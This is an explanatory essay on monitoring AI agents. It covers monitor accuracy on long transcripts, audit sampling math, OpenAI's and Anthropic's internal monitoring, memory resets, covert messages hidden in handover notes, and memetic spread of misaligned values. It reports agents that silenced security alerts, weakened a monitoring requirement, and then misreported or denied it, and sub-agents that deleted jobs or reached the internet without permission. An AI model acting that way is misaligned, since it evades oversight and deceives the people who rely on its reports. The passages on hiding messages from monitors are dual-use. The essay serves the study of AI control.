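To remedy this, Yang and colleagues split the monitor's work between two model calls. The first reads the full transcript and extracts a neutral list of relevant facts, called the ledger, and the second rates the agent from the ledger alone. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation in transcripts above 50,000 tokens, though the weakest model, Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder ones. The comparison was somewhat tilted in the ledger's favor, because each kind of violation had its own prompt for extracting the relevant facts, while the ordinary monitor was only told to look for anything concerning.

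### What a single transcript cannot show

Telling a monitor what to check can improve its accuracy a lot, even when the text is short. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked monitors whether an online service had leaked one customer's data to another. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type when the customer had asked for a delivery address. Nine models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy on these cases, while a 20-line program got every one right. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean answers approved, so guessing earns 50%.) When Xu added a rule to check whether the value was the right kind, the average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

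No instruction helps if the transcript contains no evidence. When the service gives a customer somebody else's address, the answer may look exactly like a correct one. Xu uses a standard result to put a ceiling on any monitor that reads one transcript. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the probabilities of the possible transcripts in clean and in leaking runs, and let *A* be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. Then

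balanced accuracy = ½[*P*₀(*A*) + 1 − *P*₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½[*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)] ≤ ½ + ½TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between *P*₀ and *P*₁ for any set of transcripts. If clean and leaking runs produce identical transcripts, TV is 0 and the best possible score is 50%. If they never produce the same transcript, TV is 1 and a perfect monitor is possible.

Xu then varied the length of synthetic agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns, always placing the value in question in the middle. TV was zero by design, and monitors that read one transcript scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. For this kind of violation, a two-turn episode read in full is no easier to judge than a long one.

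The results changed when Xu gave the monitors a second run, which repeated the request with only the other customer's data altered, and a rule to block the answer if the two values differed. Most of the seven monitors did well on short sessions. As sessions grew to 64 turns, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B fell from nearly perfect to barely above chance, losing up to 39 points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average score falls smoothly with length, but no individual model follows that pattern, and scores on short sessions did not predict which models would collapse. These are older models (the other five include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), so the split of two to five may not carry over to current ones. A developer would still need to test a monitor on transcripts as long as those it will be used on.

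### Finding the step that went wrong

Models also become worse at finding the cause of a failure as runs get longer, though this is a different task from detecting misconduct. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models failed runs and asked for the critical error, defined as the earliest step at which acting correctly, and continuing correctly from there, would have saved the run. Only the exact step counted as correct. The accuracy of existing methods, which included both simple prompts to seven models and three more elaborate systems, fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on the longest. Qi and colleagues' own system, which keeps nearby steps in detail and condenses distant ones, stayed above 20%.

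Part of this decline comes from the scoring. A random guess is right about one time in nine in the set with the shortest runs, which average 8.7 steps, and about one time in 120 in the set with the longest, which average 120 steps of software work. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47% on the short runs, roughly 4 times chance, and 17% on the long ones, roughly 21 times chance. The 17% still matters to someone who has to repair the agent, but it doesn't prove that the model analyzed the long runs less well.

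Qi and colleagues also did not vary length. They sorted existing trajectories by it, and the long ones came from different tasks than the short ones. The kind of task matters a good deal. Gemini found the critical error in 53% of the customer-service runs and 31% of the research-question runs, though both sets average about 29 steps. The simple prompts also cut off transcripts that were too long, so the models may not have received the relevant passage. When Qi and colleagues made their own system cut transcripts in the same way, its average on the customer-service and software runs fell from 39% to 18%.

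Human annotators also had more trouble with long runs. Two annotators picked the same critical step 91% of the time for the customer-service runs and 67% of the time for the longer software runs. The 67% already excludes 24 of 110 runs on which no two of the three annotators agreed.

In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 mistakes, more than seven per run, and longer runs had more. The agent later repaired 62% of the mistakes that had not caused the failure. Each extra mistake makes diagnosis harder, because it could be wrongly blamed for the failure. But extra mistakes can help a monitor that only has to decide whether something is wrong, because it needs to notice only one of them.

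### Longer runs that were easier to monitor

The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a version of Kimi-K2.6 to have unusual control over its written reasoning, and ran it in 17 SHADE-Arena environments where it had a hidden side task alongside its ordinary one. The monitor, GPT-5.5, read the task and the agent's reasoning but not its tool calls.

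The score is the share of completed side tasks that the monitor flagged multiplied by the share of clean runs that it did not flag. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of completed side tasks and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Among runs in which the agent completed the side task, the score generally rose with the number of steps and approached 1 for the longer runs. Telling the agent to conceal the side task lowered the score, mostly in the shorter runs. The original Kimi-K2.6 was easy to monitor at every length observed, though most of its successful runs were long.

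Here, too, nobody varied the length while holding the rest constant. The agent took as many steps as it needed, so a long run may be one with a harder side task. Another experiment by Yong and colleagues makes this plausible. They trained a smaller model in the same way and gave it physics questions as side tasks. Its score was 0.16 below the untrained model's on questions it could answer without written reasoning, but only 0.07 below on questions that required written reasoning. If difficulty forces an agent to write more about what it is doing, difficulty explains at least some of the apparent effect of length.

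So this finding doesn't suggest that developers should let agents run longer to catch them. Adding several hundred thousand tokens of unrelated coding to one of these runs would lengthen it without making the side task more visible.

### More evidence, less attention

Lengthening a transcript never lowers the ceiling that Xu describes, because an ideal monitor could ignore the new text and judge the old part as before. The ceiling rises if the new text contains further signs of misconduct. Real monitors fall short of the ceiling, and the experiments with added text suggest that this shortfall grows with the length of the input. Detection therefore improves with length only if the ceiling rises by more than the shortfall grows.

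Suppose a monitor detects each sign of misconduct independently, with probability *p*. If a run contains *m* signs, the monitor detects the misconduct with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. In the table, which uses invented values, a short run has 10 equal parts and a long run has 100.

| Run | Chance of noticing each sign | One sign in the whole run | One sign in every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 10% | 65% |
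| Long, slight loss of attention | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| Long, larger loss | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Long, severe loss | 0.5% | 0.5% | 39% |

If a run contains only one sign of misbehavior, extra length can only make detection harder. Martin and Roger created this situation. If signs appear throughout, a run ten times as long is easier to judge unless the chance of noticing each sign falls by about a factor of ten. The agents that Yong and colleagues studied were probably closer to this second case, since a side task with many steps gives the agent many chances to write about it. But clean runs also accumulate things that look suspicious as they get longer, and Yang and colleagues' ratings show that a monitor can treat these as evidence against an innocent agent.

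By the same reasoning, capping the length of the shop agent's episodes makes a leaked customer list easier for the monitor to find if the leak is a single command. But if the agent has been doing slightly odd things all month, each short episode contains only a little of the evidence, and the monitor may let every one pass.

### Judging a run in segments

A monitor does not need a cap to avoid long inputs. It can divide a finished run into segments and judge each one without the rest. Conversely, a cap produces this kind of review if the monitor starts from nothing in each episode. The simplest rule is to flag the run if any segment looks bad. With *n* segments, a false-alarm rate *f* per segment and a chance *c* of catching misconduct in each segment of a bad run, and with independent judgements,

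clean runs flagged = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

bad runs flagged = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

Small per-segment rates add up over a long transcript. If results are independent across 100 segments, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per segment gives about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If every segment contains weak evidence that the monitor catches 2% of the time, it has about an 87% chance of catching some of it.

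| Segments | Clean runs flagged (*f* = 0.1%) | Bad runs flagged (*c* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs of 100 segments each, and agents misbehaved in 10 of them. The monitor flags about 9 of the 10, along with 951 clean runs, so a reviewer would have to check more than a hundred flagged runs for each real case. Making each segment a separate episode would still produce about 1,000 false alarms. Each flag would then point to a short piece of finished work, but a flag on a segment of a long run can do the same.

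Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor miss more misconduct. For the monitor to flag only 1% of clean runs, its false-alarm rate must be 0.01% per segment. If its suspicion scores follow a bell curve, and misconduct shifts the curve upwards without changing its shape, the stricter threshold cuts the catch rate per segment from 2% to 0.37%. Over 100 segments, the chance of detection drops from 87% to 31%.

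The 87% also depends on the misses being independent, which is unlikely because the same model reads every segment with the same instructions. If it accepts the agent's excuse for opening customer files once, it will probably accept it again. Suppose the monitor can recognise the misconduct in only some of the bad runs. Each row below has an average catch rate of 2% per segment.

| Bad runs in which the monitor can see the problem | Catch rate per segment in those runs | Bad runs flagged over 100 segments |
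|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 87% |
| Half | 4% | 49% |
| One in five | 10% | 20% |
| One in ten | 20% | 10% |

In the last row, the monitor catches nearly all of the one tenth of runs that it can interpret and none of the rest, so dividing the rest into more segments wouldn't help. False alarms also tend to cluster. A harmless job that needs unusual permissions might set off the monitor twenty times, but the company would have only one clean run to check, rather than the twenty it would have if each alarm came from a different run. Such clustering lowers both the 9.5% and the 87%. A developer can estimate both figures only by testing the monitor on complete runs, since an average over separate segments doesn't show which errors occur together.

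Flagging a run because of its single worst segment also makes poor use of weak evidence. The monitor could instead add up the scores of all the segments. The table below compares the two rules under the bell-curve assumption, with independent scores and thresholds that flag 1% of clean runs. A strong sign in the table is one that the monitor would catch 90% of the time at the original threshold.

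| Evidence in a bad run of 100 segments | Flag any single high score | Add up the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A weak sign in every segment | 31% | nearly 100% |
| A strong sign in one segment | 75% | 3% |

Adding scores works well for weak, widespread signs, because chance variation partly cancels out while the signs accumulate, but it works badly for a single strong sign, because ordinary variation in the other 99 segments hides it. Since nobody knows in advance which kind of misconduct to expect, it makes sense to use both rules and accept some extra false alarms. Adding would be less effective than it looks here if the scores were correlated.

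Yang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 failed to combine scattered evidence in long trajectories. It may therefore be safer to have the model score segments and ordinary code add the scores than to have the model assess the whole transcript at once. The same code could add scores across capped episodes if the company records which episodes belong to the same job or agent.

### Patterns that no segment contains

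Scores don't help when every segment looks normal by itself. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $200 per complaint. The agent refunds $150 in segment 3, loses track of the case, and refunds another $150 for the same complaint in segment 70. The total is over the limit, but each refund is within it and looks like hundreds of proper ones. In Xu's notation, TV is zero for either segment alone and large for the two together. If the monitor flags 0.1% of ordinary refunds, it flags at least one of these two about 0.2% of the time, and a more capable monitor would have no more information to use.

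Overlapping segments solve this only if both refunds fall within one segment. A running list of complaint numbers and amounts would reveal the double payment with little effort, if someone had thought to keep one. Some evidence suggests that tracking connections is more useful than reading more text. Xu cites experiments by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which a monitor that followed suspicious links across a series of code changes did considerably better than monitors with more of the raw history.

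If segments 3 and 70 were separate episodes, a person could read each one in full and approve both refunds. The reviewer of the later episode would need a record of the earlier one, even though the agent had started afresh.

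## What does an audit find when only some episodes are read?

An audit that reads a small random sample of episodes will probably catch an agent that misbehaves in many of them, but will probably miss one that misbehaves only once. This favours short episodes. If an agent misbehaves in 100 short episodes, a reviewer who reads 5% of all episodes and recognises any misbehaviour in them has a 99.4% chance of catching it. If the same conduct fills a single long episode, the chance is 5%. But a short episode may show too little for a reviewer to recognise the problem, which can cancel the advantage.

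### The chance of catching at least one

Coverage is the share of episodes that an audit can draw on. It excludes episodes with no stored transcript and episodes run with a tool that was not connected to the monitoring system. The sampling rate, *s*, is the share of covered episodes that a reviewer reads. Recall, *r*, is the probability that the reviewer, who may be a person or a model, recognises a bad episode after reading it.

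The audit catches any one covered bad episode with probability *sr*. For *k* bad episodes, the formula for a run judged in segments applies here too, again assuming independent results:

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*

With perfect recall, the results are as follows.

| Sampling rate | 1 bad episode | 10 bad episodes | 100 bad episodes | 1,000 bad episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
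| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

A reviewer who samples 5% of episodes can expect to read 5% of an agent's misconduct, whether the episodes are long or short. If all the misconduct is in one long episode, the reviewer has a 5% chance of reading all of it and a 95% chance of reading none. If it is spread over 100 short episodes, the reviewer will almost certainly read some of it, which is enough for someone who only needs to learn that the agent is misbehaving.

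However, an audit may catch the first bad episode late. The average number of bad episodes up to and including the first one caught is 1/(*sr*), which is 20 at a sampling rate of 5% and 500 at 0.2%. If the online shop's agent leaked one customer's card number per episode, an audit at 0.2% would on average discover the problem after 500 customers' numbers had been leaked.

Coverage matters separately from the sampling rate, because reading more of the covered episodes can't reveal bad ones outside them. Suppose the shop audits 10% of the episodes run through its main coding tool and none of those run through a second tool, which handles half the work, so that it audits 5% of episodes overall. If there are 100 bad episodes, the chance of catching at least one is 99.5% when they are split evenly between the tools, but zero when they all come from the second tool.

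### When each episode reveals less

In the comparison so far, the reviewer always recognises misconduct in the episodes they read, whatever their length. Suppose instead that a reviewer is certain to recognise the misconduct in one long episode but has only a limited chance of recognising it in each of 100 short ones.

| Recall per short episode | Chance of catching at least one of 100, *s* = 0.2% | Same, *s* = 5% |
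|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 92% |
| 10% | 2% | 39% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5% |

In the last row, the chances are the same as for the single long episode, so splitting the run no longer helps. In general, at low sampling rates, splitting a run into *k* bad episodes helps the audit as long as recall falls by less than a factor of *k*. Because recall can fall that far, short episodes probably help whenever each one contains some visible sign of trouble. They hurt the audit when no episode contains any, as with the shop agent's two refunds for the same complaint. Recall can also rise in short episodes, because monitors find a single harmful action more easily with less text around it.

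If an agent misbehaves only once, capping episode length does not change the chance that an audit samples the episode where it happened. A single file leak occurs in one episode, whether that episode has 15 steps or 1,500, and an audit that samples 5% of episodes has a 5% chance of picking it.

The shop could also get the benefit of small samples without capping episode length, because the benefit comes from the size of the unit the auditor samples, which need not be a whole episode. If staff cut a month-long run into 100 stretches and read five at random, they are as likely to find misconduct that recurs throughout the run as they would be if the work had been done in 100 separate episodes.

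Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its own risk assessment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises the argument in four steps: a model that tries to cause harm would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where monitors are running, the company would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. Anthropic limits this argument to threats it can reverse, which is sensible because the formula allows for many bad episodes before the first is caught. It also leaves out widespread deliberate underperformance, which is hard to recognise in any one episode. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) doubts that the company would notice even the remaining threats, partly because it already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour, and a more dangerous kind might not stand out from it. This is a serious objection to the value of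 *r* in the formula, because a reviewer who dismisses one attempt as ordinary sloppiness will probably dismiss the others too.

### What a clean sample rules out

If an audit finds nothing, the rate of bad episodes could still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the reviewer has perfect recall. The chance that *n* random episodes are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

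upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

If a reviewer reads 300 episodes and finds no bad ones, a rate of bad episodes above 1% is implausible. If the reviewer reads only 20 and finds none, the upper bound is 15%, or 30 of the 200 episodes the shop ran in a month. (An exact calculation for a sample from only 200 gives 26.) If the reviewer recognises only a fraction *r* of the bad episodes, the bound after reading *n* episodes becomes 3/(*nr*), so a reviewer who recognises half of the bad episodes has to read twice as many episodes to reach the same conclusion.

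Ruling out rare misconduct takes an impractical amount of reading. To rule out a rate above one in a million, an auditor needs to read three million episodes and find no misconduct. At ten minutes per episode, that would take 500,000 hours.

The bound also requires independent episodes, meaning that knowing how one went doesn't help to predict another. Say the shop reads 300 episodes, 30 from each of ten agents, and each agent keeps its own memory between jobs. If an agent that misbehaves does so in every episode, the 30 readings for each agent amount to one observation. The shop has then checked ten agents and not 300 episodes, and the bound on the share of bad agents is 26%. Cases in between are more likely. If episodes from the same agent have a correlation of ρ, and the audit reads *m* per agent, the sample is worth about

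*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent episodes. With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 readings are worth 77, and the bound rises from 1% to about 4%.

A developer can't turn one long run into strong evidence just by cutting it into many episodes. If every episode inherits the same notes and unfinished code, reading more of them adds less evidence than their number suggests. Using the same model in every episode causes a milder form of this problem, because any fault in the model is present in all of them.

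### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI said in March 2026 that a monitor read 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and the system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. In five months it read tens of millions of trajectories, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. (OpenAI later moved to a layered system that includes a random 5% sample.)

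If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the moderate alerts make up at most one trajectory in 20,000, and the 3/*n* bound for the highest level would be about one in seven million. But that bound limits how often the monitor raises a highest-level alert, not how often an agent schemes. To bound the rate of scheming, an outsider would need to know the monitor's recall for scheming, and nobody has a collection of real cases on which to measure it.

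The missing traffic, which OpenAI put at less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups. If the missing trajectories are of average size, 0.1% of 20 million would be 20,000. The gap is small for an agent whose work is spread across the company, but it would include all the work of an agent that runs only in a set-up that is not covered.

### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a system that samples actions instead of episodes. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 runs on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that agents produce. Each time it runs, it also reads the earlier actions in the episode, so it sees an action if it checks that action or any later one.

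This design covers long episodes better than short ones. If Anthropic draws 10% of actions at random, an action with 49 others after it has a 99.5% chance of being covered by at least one check, while the last action of an episode has only a 10% chance. Averaging this chance over an episode's *N* actions gives the following.

| Actions in the episode | Share of actions that the monitor sees | Times it reads each action, on average |
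|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 15 | 52% | 0.8 |
| 50 | 82% | 2.6 |
| 500 | 98% | 25 |

The last column shows how much the monitor reads, including the re-reading that makes monitors expensive on long runs. With the sampling rate fixed at 10%, a cap of 15 actions would cut this reading to about a thirtieth of its level at 500, but it would also leave nearly half of all actions unseen. A company that shortens its episodes should therefore raise the sampling rate. If the monitor checked every 15-action episode once, at the end, it would see every action and read less than one and a quarter times as much as it would with the random checks.

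By August the system had changed. The new rates depend on where the activity takes place; thezvi quotes them from that month's risk report, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) also lists them. Some of the monitors read only what the agent wrote in a single call to the model, while others also read the input, which normally includes what happened before.

| Activity | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
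|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful tool calls from the most common coding software | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Input and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

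The fuller monitor also reads everything the output-only monitors flag. These rates cover most internal users. Anthropic leaves out some non-coding uses, though it logs most of them.

If Anthropic draws calls at random, the 0.2% rate is less alarming for long episodes than it looks. An episode of 500 calls has a 63% chance of at least one check, while an episode of 15 calls has a 3% chance. Splitting the 500 calls among many short episodes would leave the chance of at least one check at 63%, but each check would show the monitor less of what the agent was doing. For agents that do brief jobs on that surface, the audit is very unlikely to catch misconduct unless it recurs hundreds of times.

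Outside this system, Anthropic had to rely on noticing the damage. ai.rud.is describes how an employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. One of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It also acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only samples of its evaluations, and only after the fact.

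Outside evaluators found gaps in both companies' monitoring in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and ai.rud.is. The companies say they have fixed at least some of these gaps.

### Models can read everything, people cannot

Anthropic has twice had software go through an entire archive. One archive held chats from platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them, recorded during eleven months when the filters against biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges in that time. These were conversations, not agent runs, but an audit of agents would work the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts.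 Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse in those 92 transcripts.

The reassurance this gives differs between the groups. Staff read all 62, so only their judgement limits that result. For the test exercises, 30 clean readings put an upper bound of 10% on the rate of problems, or about 38 of the 378. All 92 readings came from transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, so they provide no evidence about the rest. Confidence about those depends on Sonnet 5's recall. Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were too short to be much help to anyone building a weapon.

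In the larger search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for evaluations in which models had reached the open internet without permission, and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If each incident occupied one transcript, a 5% random sample would have had a 19% chance of including any of them, and a 0.2% sample less than 1%. Only a complete review is much use for events this rare. One of the four incidents dated from January but was discovered only in August. Both searches were possible because the transcripts still existed, so storing every transcript can be worthwhile even for a company that at first reads only some of them.

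Having people review every trajectory is impractical at this scale. Reviewing 20 million trajectories in five months, at ten minutes each, would take about 4,000 people working full-time. In February, Anthropic's monitor flagged around 10,000 items a week. After automatic filtering and summarising, a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. By August, the number of transcripts read was about 50 a week. At the 30 to 40 minutes per record that annotators needed for the TRAIL dataset, reading 50 would take one person less than a working week.

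People could check what the monitors miss by reading random episodes that no monitor flagged. But if they used all 50 of their weekly readings on this for a year and found nothing bad, they could rule out only rates of bad episodes above about 0.12%. Among 20 million episodes, that would allow about 23,000 bad ones. To learn much about a monitor's recall, a company has to plant bad transcripts and count how many the monitor misses.

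### What outsiders would need to know

In Anthropic's February report, the monitor flagged 91% of 187 artificial transcripts with subtle attacks, all 37 in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute, 98% of another 46, and all five of the real trajectories that staff had edited to include misconduct. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because those sets are small. By the same reasoning as for clean samples, flagging 37 out of 37 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 8%, and flagging all five edited trajectories, which are the most realistic of the test cases, is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

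These tests did not include the filter that follows the monitor. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises this omission because the filter can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged correctly. It also finds OpenAI's main evidence weak. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, but employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

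According to thezvi's reading of the August report, Anthropic's second-stage filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true ones, so overall recall in those cases is below 50% however good the monitor is. This may still be a reasonable tradeoff. Halving recall has the same effect in the formula as halving the sampling rate, so a company can compensate by having models check twice as much, whereas it could not find 185 times as many human readers. Thezvi points out that this works only if the filter loses true cases more or less at random. If it always discards the same kind of misconduct, more sampling won't find it.

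GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of agents' output they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of test attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Multiplying the three shares gives the probability of catching one bad episode. With invented values of 25% monitored, 40% reaching a reviewer and 80% escalated, that probability is 8%. An agent that misbehaved in ten episodes would then have a 57% chance of triggering an investigation, if the results were independent. Anthropic's August figures supply much of what GovAI asks for on coverage and some of what it asks for on the filter. The calculation also depends on the test attacks resembling what a misaligned agent would do, which GovAI asks companies to ensure.

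## What does clearing an agent's memory between episodes remove?

A reset alone clears only the agent's working context. A plan or misunderstanding that exists only in that context disappears when the episode ends. Anything the agent wrote elsewhere stays until somebody deletes it, and whatever training put into the model's weights is still there in the next episode. How useful a reset is therefore depends on where else the agent can leave information.

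| Where information can persist | Does a reset clear it? | Can a reviewer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Yes | Yes, if the transcript is complete |
| Compaction summary | Yes, unless the next episode starts with it | Yes, if it is text |
| Memory store | No, somebody has to delete the entries | Text entries yes, numerical ones no |
| Files and code | No, somebody has to restore the old version | Yes, but there may be too much to read |
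| Shared services, such as chat channels or websites | No | Only with access, and only if the reviewer knows where to look |
| Other running agents | No | Only through their own transcripts |
| Model weights | No, the developer has to go back to an earlier copy | Not directly |

### What builds up within a run

Some problems do build up in the working context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company let some staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods, then paused access after the model took unwanted actions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. The company gives no figures, so it isn't clear how long a run must be before the forgetting starts, but an agent that begins a new episode at least reads its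 instructions again.

An agent can also remember an instruction and apply it where it doesn't belong. On 3 October 2026 a researcher at OpenAI asked an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from the workplace chat app Slack into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post anything in Slack while searching. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that 82 messages later, while repairing the software for the job, the agent extended this rule to the automatic alerts that go to the company's security team. (Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* gives 82 as the number of messages the agent had reviewed.) According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent had at first judged that the rule did not cover safety alerts, and a sub-agent had warned against silencing them. It then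 changed its mind and had the sub-agent silence them. The monitor kept recording, but no person received an alert, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

If the repair had been a separate episode with its own instructions, the rule about Slack might never have come up. But somebody would have had to brief the new agent, and they could easily have passed on "don't post in Slack" without saying that it applied only to the search.

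A constraint did change in a handover three days later. An agent using GPT-6 Astra was copying part of one program into another, and a different agent had told it never to disable the monitor. Help Net Security reports that the Astra agent weakened this requirement when it passed the work to a sub-agent, asking only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the code it was copying from. Both agents then took that as permission to leave the monitor out. When the user asked about it, the Astra agent denied having removed anything. The same kind of handover happens between episodes whenever one agent continues another's work. Shorter episodes therefore leave less time for instructions to fade during a run, but they add handovers in which instructions can change.

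A reset also would not have undone the damage in either case, because the changes were in the software. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring switched off. OpenAI was still monitoring the agent, but not the work it had launched.

OpenAI reported both incidents on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearing memory would help only in the first case, because it would remove a misreading that developed over 82 messages, but a tendency to evade monitoring would be in the weights and so present at the start of every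 new episode. Among other tests, OpenAI plans to run agents repeatedly from the same point and see how they continue, which should help distinguish between the two explanations.

An agent's misreading of an instruction can survive compaction. If the agent wrongly writes in its summary that it must not send alerts, it will continue to withhold them, and it will no longer have the original instruction to compare with the summary. A reviewer can still find the original in the transcript. The mistake also survives if the system ends the episode and gives the same summary to a new agent, so ending the episode this way is mostly the same as compaction.

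### How much fits in a handover note

A developer can limit what passes between episodes to a short note. Suppose the online shop's agent may leave its successor 500 tokens, and the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000^500 possible notes, so one note can carry at most

500 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits

or about one kilobyte. This is enough for detailed instructions, including unwelcome ones, such as a description of what the monitor tends to miss. But 500 tokens are only about 375 words, which a person can read in under two minutes. Reading the notes from all 200 of the shop's monthly episodes would take a little over five hours, compared with 83 hours for the full transcripts.

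The 8,300 bits are an upper limit. A note could carry that much only if every token were equally likely at every position, and a reviewer would notice such a note because it would be gibberish. If a sensible note leaves the agent about ten plausible choices for each token, it can carry 500 × log₂(10), or about 1,700 bits.

A message hidden in an innocent-looking note would have to be smaller still. Suppose the note has 50 places where the agent could equally well use either of two words, such as "fix" or "repair". Those choices carry 50 bits without changing the note's meaning to a human reader. Fifty bits can't spell out a new plan, but they can select one of 2^50 (about a quadrillion) messages that writer and reader both already know. With a single bit, the agent could tell its successor whether anybody checked the last episode. The successor has to know the code, and after a reset it can't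 remember having agreed on one. However, two agents running on the same model might arrive at the same code independently, so a developer shouldn't rely too much on this obstacle. Having a different model rewrite each note would scramble most such choices, but it might lose details that the next agent needs.

The table compares the note with other things the next agent might receive, at the same reading speed of 240 words a minute.

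| What the next agent receives | Upper limit | Time for a person to read it |
|---|---|---|
| A form with 20 fields and four options for each | 40 bits | under a minute |
| A note of 500 tokens | 8,300 bits | under 2 minutes |
| The whole 8,000-token record of the tax fix | 133,000 bits | 25 minutes |
| A project folder with 100 megabytes of text | 800 million bits | about 1,200 hours |

The last row shows the problem with relying on the note. The shop's next agent needs the code as well as the note, and the code has room for almost 100,000 times as much. An agent could put a message in a comment or a test file, and a reviewer who read only the note would miss it. A reviewer can instead compare the folder before and after each episode and read only the changes, which for the tax fix means one deleted line. This works well for small jobs but less well for agents that write thousands of lines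 per episode.

Notes can also accumulate. If each agent adds a 500-token note and its successor reads all the earlier ones, the notes total 100,000 tokens after 200 episodes, and the new agent starts with a long context again. A limit on note length works best if each note replaces the previous one, because everything passed on from earlier episodes then has to fit into 500 tokens.

### Values that spread through memory

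Developers have good reasons to give agents more memory than a single note. The shop's agent works faster if it doesn't have to relearn each month how the tax code is organised. A memory store, often shared by many agents, lets them save text or numerical data in one episode and retrieve it in any later one.

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this kind of memory could turn a model that schemes rarely or never into one that schemes consistently. ("Memetic" refers to ideas that spread as people, or here agents, copy them.) In a few unusual episodes, an agent might form a long-term goal. In Redwood's example, an agent dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems and secretly leaves a memory that encourages later agents to do something about it. Later agents read the memory, and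 some of them adopt the goal and add memories of their own. The goals that agents deliberately pass on would tend to be long-term ones, because an agent that cares only about finishing today's job has no comparable reason to influence its successors, and many long-term goals that involve gaining influence are dangerous.

If this happened, tests before release could miss it completely. The goal would be rare or absent at that stage, and testers can't easily reproduce a memory store in which months of entries have built on one another. A developer could fill a test store with as many invented entries as the real one will hold, but those entries would not have gone through the same selection.

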